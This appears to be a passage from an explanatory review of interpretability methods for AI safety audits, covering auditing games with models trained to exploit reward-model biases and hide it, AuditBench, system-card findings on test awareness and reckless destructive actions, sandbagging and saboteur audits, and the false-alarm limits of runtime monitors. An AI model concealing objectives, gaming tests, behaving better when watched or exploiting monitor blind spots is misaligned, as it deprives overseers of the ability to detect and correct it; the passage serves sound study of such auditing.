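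A description can still be useful when some of its details are wrong. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the model Qwen3-8B to identify facts such as a writer's native language or the period in which a book was written. It usually did better when given the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's own activity than when given the original text. The descriptions brought out information that the model contained but could not output when asked directly.

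But Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training kept improving the reconstruction while making the descriptions worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague. Neither longer training nor any of the changes to the method helped the descriptions show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Showing this requires information about what the model would have done without the hint, and the researchers suspect that the activity may contain little of it.

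Šekrst and Geld propose testing, one at a time, claims about what a state does. An auditor would edit the claim and run both versions through the reconstructor. If its output ĥ hardly changed, the score would give the claim no support, and the auditor would mark it as unverified. If ĥ did change, the auditor could add the difference between the two outputs to the model's activity and see whether the model behaved as the claim predicted. Dingeto's results suggest that many claims would fail at the first step, although Dingeto tested claims about the text, not the model's reasoning.

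## Safety audits of language models

Auditors can treat descriptions of a model's components as leads and check them against the model's behaviour. Researchers use auditing games to measure how much such leads help. They plant an unwanted behaviour in a model, then ask people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is.

### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), who trained a chatbot to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. A reward model predicts which answers people will prefer, and developers often train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A biased reward model might, for example, give a higher score to any answer that recommends a film.

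Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. It has three stages:

1. The model learns from synthetic documents that describe 52 reward-model biases.
2. The model learns to exploit the biases in its answers. Marks and colleagues used example answers and then reinforcement learning, while the replication used pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Both left a few biases out of this stage. The replicated model exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.
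3. The model learns to resist attempts to make it confess. Before this stage, the replicated model would explain that its film recommendations came from biases in the reward model. Afterwards, it described them as helpful suggestions.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the original model found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists sparse autoencoder features among the techniques that led teams to it. Those features had an advantage because Marks and colleagues had trained the autoencoder on the model's own activity and on the synthetic documents.

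The replication used an ordinary autoencoder without this advantage. The researchers added up each feature's activity at the token that introduces the model's reply, then read through the 20 most active features. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as by putting a country's population in brackets, writing numbers with unnecessary decimal places, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. The feature connects quirks that would seem unrelated to someone reading only the model's answers. It was also active on the synthetic documents about the biases. However, the researchers already knew the objective when they found this feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not.

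They also tried two methods that need no access to the model's internals: having the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and having it continue a passage about an assistant with strange habits. In the original game, these revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. In the replication, the third training stage reduced both rates to almost zero.

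AI agents have also played the original game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to winning, but an outside auditor may not have the training data. Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, so these rates may overstate how well the agent would do on other models.

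### AuditBench

One game with one model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models for AuditBench. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and uncritical praise only for Anthropic's researchers. They trained each behaviour into models using either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

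The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It investigated each test model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used another model to write many varied passages for the test model to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. The second and third best tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%, and none of the three needs access to the test model's internals.

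The five tools that used the model's internals helped much less:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | weaker | +0.9 points |
| Documents | stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | stronger | −3.8 points |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four types, although they helped in individual cases. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On the version with documents and weaker training, the agent found this scepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with autoencoder features about AI governance and criticism of government. Two of the tools without internal access did better, with 15 out of 16.

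An accurate description doesn't help if the agent fails to see what it implies. One test model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The autoencoder showed directly relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never tested for cheating. A more capable agent might have followed up on these features, so the results may understate how useful the descriptions could be.

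### How the behaviour was planted

The AuditBench results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. Szablewski and colleagues examined this effect in 61 small models. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted them until the models showed the quirk about equally often. Internal tools still revealed the quirk much more easily in some models than in others.

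In the most realistic method, the researchers gave a model a quirk by changing part of its original training data instead of adding a separate round of training at the end. This often made the quirk harder to find. Quirks were usually even harder to find when a model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

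Planting a behaviour can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published test models that made yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. The models' general chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Some no longer gave any reason when asked to explain a decision, so an auditor who questioned them would do badly for a reason unrelated to concealment. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 with a gentler method. One simple tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into likely next words improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

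Realistic training made quirks harder to find in the first study. In the second, damage from unrealistic training made one tool less effective. A success rate on planted behaviours could therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate for behaviours that arise in ordinary training.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested internal tools on such behaviours. The researchers collected surprising answers from ordinary models and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B was shown a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, and in 26 of 30 attempts it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had probably caused it.

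Each experiment showed whether a particular edit changed the behaviour. An edit counted as changing it if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by at most 15. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use sparse autoencoder features, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity.

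None of the three tools improved the predictions. Predictors from two other companies gave similar results, and so did an overnight search for better ways to use the tools. The tools' outputs did affect individual answers, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped it. In one helpful case, the `randomNum` mistake, the natural language autoencoder's description included "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the right cause.

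The descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but almost never connected the two. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour. Most descriptions of model components also leave out this link.

### System cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report its safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (September 2025) was the company's first to include tests with mechanistic interpretability tools. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features that seemed to represent artificial or test-like situations were active when the model read emails meant to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features, the model much less often mentioned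 being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

This finding is based on an intervention as well as a description. It matters for every test done without access to the model's internals, because a model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its Claude Mythos 5 system card that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them, which might not be apparent from a transcript.

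Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, discuss how far to trust such claims. A system card might report that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them otherwise, and their experiments suggest that reading internal activity gives only limited evidence of this. They accept that the behaviours in system cards are often more sophisticated than the ones they tested, and so may have clearer internal representations. They recommend that system cards state which findings came only from the tools and which a reader could have learned from the transcript. Most cards do not, so readers usually cannot tell how much the tools added.

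### Actual and intended behaviour

Even a complete and correct description describes only what a system does. Suppose a cash machine should charge a one-dollar fee but charges two dollars because of a bug. In every run, the new balance equals the old balance minus the withdrawal minus 2. Daikon would report this as an invariant, and a prover could verify it. The invariant would also do well in mutation testing, because most changes to the calculation would violate it. Only someone who knows the intended fee can see that the invariant describes a bug.

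Neural networks have the same problem. If a model recommends a film in every conversation that researchers observe, a feature for film recommendations will look like a normal part of how it answers. In the replicated auditing game, the habits were odd enough for a reader to notice. Others would be harder to judge, such as the preference for lower doses for Asian patients that Wang and colleagues trained into one test model. The description "active on a patient's ethnicity when choosing a dose" would fit both that model and one that had correctly learned that some drugs need different doses in different populations.

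An audit therefore needs a separate statement of what the system should do. For some neural networks, researchers have generated that statement automatically.

### Trusted algorithms and labelled data

Neural networks are increasingly replacing conventional algorithms in jobs such as choosing the quality of a video stream. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) takes its references for correct behaviour from the older algorithms, which engineers designed deliberately and companies have used for years. The method, SpecTRA, works from records of what these algorithms did, so it doesn't need their source code.

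SpecTRA looks for conditions in which the references collectively rule something out. Suppose a video can play at four quality levels:

| Conditions | Reference A chose | Reference B chose | Specification for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow connection, little video stored | lowest | lowest or second | choose the lowest or second |
| Unsteady connection, some video stored | lowest or second | third or highest | none, since all four occur |

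Using several references keeps the specification from reproducing one algorithm's flaws. SpecTRA groups similar records into boxes, each of which gives a range for every input, such as connection speed. Every box must contain at least a minimum share of the useful records and allow at most a fixed number of outputs, and together the boxes must cover most of the records. SpecTRA also keeps the boxes small, because a large box would apply a rule to conditions that nobody observed. The resulting specifications revealed previously unknown faults in neural networks for video streaming and internet traffic control.

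Chaudhary and colleagues present these specifications as guidance, not strict requirements. Engineers use the networks because they perform better than the older algorithms, so their outputs must sometimes differ from those of the older algorithms. A violation of a specification could therefore be a fault or an improvement.

Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *AutoSpec* that SpecTRA can't help where no such algorithm exists. AutoSpec needs only examples with correct outputs. It trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the examples by questions such as whether the connection is faster than some value. Each final group becomes a box, and the outputs in it set the permitted range. Across four applications, these specifications had F1 scores up to 53% higher than human-written ones.

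AutoSpec also calculates a lower bound on each rule's accuracy from Hoeffding's inequality, which Yan and colleagues used for neuron descriptions. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a measured accuracy of 97% gives a lower bound of 96.45%. This accuracy counts every example outside a rule's box as correct. If the box holds 2% of the examples and the rule is wrong on half of those, the rule is still 99% accurate. The bound also assumes that the rule was chosen before seeing the data, but AutoSpec calculates the bound from the same examples it used to produce the rule.

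The examples must also come from a source other than the network under test. If the network itself produced the "correct" outputs, AutoSpec would again describe only what the network does.

Both methods suit networks that take a few measurements and choose among a few outputs, whereas a language model can take any text and write any text in reply. No older algorithm answers medical questions, writes stories and fixes code well enough to serve as a reference, and a question can have many good answers. A calculator can check arithmetic and a compiler can check whether code compiles, but neither can determine whether advice is manipulative. People can describe in ordinary language how a model should behave, but somebody has to interpret that description in each case.

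### Comparing two versions

Auditors can use an earlier version of the same system as a partial reference. In 2003, Stephen McCamant and Michael Ernst compared inferred specifications to predict whether upgrading a component would cause failures. Interpretability researchers make a similar comparison, called model diffing, between a model's features before and after some training.

Suppose a library routine finds an item's position in a list, counting from zero. The old version returns −1 if the item is missing, and the new version returns the length of the list. The table compares this upgrade with the feature that connected the quirks in the replicated auditing game:

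| | Library routine | Feature in Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The result is at least −1 and less than the list's length | Active mainly on technical and scientific text |
| After | The result is at least 0 and at most the list's length | Active where the model recommends films, adds decimal places or urges people to vote |
| What the change suggests | A program that checks for −1 will no longer notice missing items | Training has connected several unrelated habits |

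Each specification of the routine looks reasonable by itself, and so does each description of the feature. Comparing the two versions shows an auditor where to look, but not whether the change was intended, and it can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

Comparing features is harder than comparing invariants because the auditor has to match them first. A routine's result is still its result after an upgrade, but two separately trained autoencoders may divide the model's activity differently. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* deals with this by training the second autoencoder from a copy of the first, so that most features keep their places. If v is a feature's direction before training and w its direction afterwards, their similarity is

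cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

A feature that hasn't turned scores 1. One that turns from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6.

Researchers compared three language models before and after training on images. They kept the features that were active on images and were among the quarter whose directions had changed the most, which left between 5% and 20% of each model's features. They then looked for features that were more active on questions about positions, such as "left" and "above", and stayed active when a neutral question replaced the original. In one model, this reduced about 416,000 features to roughly 1,400.

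Removing one of the top features lowered accuracy on questions about positions by 10% to 15% on average, depending on the model, but changed accuracy on general questions about images by at most 1.5%. The drop would probably be smaller on typical questions about positions, because the researchers tested each feature on the kind of examples that activated it most. Still, the comparison produced a manageable list of features that affected the behaviour the researchers cared about.

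A smaller study, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, looked at answers in which test models hid or admitted their objectives. A comparison with the original model showed that training had created some of the differences between the two kinds of answer. Others reflected ways of writing that the original model already had and training strengthened. An auditor who studied only the trained model could easily mistake these for signs of a planted objective.

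Differences can also appear for trivial reasons, since rewording a sentence can change which features are active. An auditor should therefore run both versions on the same text and check how much the features vary between paraphrases within one version.

### Descriptions as runtime alarms

Programmers can turn an inferred invariant into a check that runs while the program is in use and raises an alarm when the invariant fails. If the invariant held only by chance in the tests, the alarm is false. For example, a check that every bank deposit is 200, 100 or 50 would raise a false alarm when a customer deposited 75.

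A system could raise an alarm whenever a component is active on text that its description doesn't cover. This would cause many false alarms if descriptions missed half of the activating phrases, as the ones Huang and colleagues tested did.

The other way is to watch a component whose description is worrying, such as "active when the model conceals something". A description that omits some of the component's uses then causes false alarms. The feature from the replicated auditing game was active when the model exploited a bias, but in the original model it was active on chemistry, so an alarm based on it might go off for chemistry homework.

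Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose ten conversations in a million involve real concealment and the alarm catches nine of them:

| Share of harmless conversations that set off the alarm | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% |

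At a false alarm rate of 1%, a person who spends five minutes on each alarm would need more than 800 hours to find nine real cases. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.001%, a developer would need about 300,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

A second automatic check could remove many false alarms before a person sees them. Investigations that edit the prompt, like those by Karvonen and colleagues, cost about $1 to $2 each, so checking 10,000 alarms would cost $10,000 to $20,000. These investigations would give better evidence about causes than another description would, but they would be too slow to stop a harmful action in progress.

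Natural language autoencoders could also flag threats without anyone choosing a component in advance, but describing every token takes a lot of compute. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied 4.7 million descriptions of conversations that involved concealment or prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the model reads. On three of four datasets, describing 5% of the tokens was almost as likely to produce a description of the threat as describing all of them. Choosing tokens by their place in the chat's structure usually worked best, and it requires no extra run of the model.

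Such a description may not be accurate enough to act on. In Denamganaï's comparisons, the true description beat fluent versions with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time. An alarm based on a description's general subject might work, but one that depends on a detail, such as whether the model is planning to deceive or reading about deception, would often be wrong.

Audits before release also produce false alarms. In the first phase of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), auditors looking for models that hid their abilities wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026), a person and an AI agent working together did better, identifying three saboteurs and flagging neither of two harmless models. But those saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and two harmless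 models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. An audit that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.
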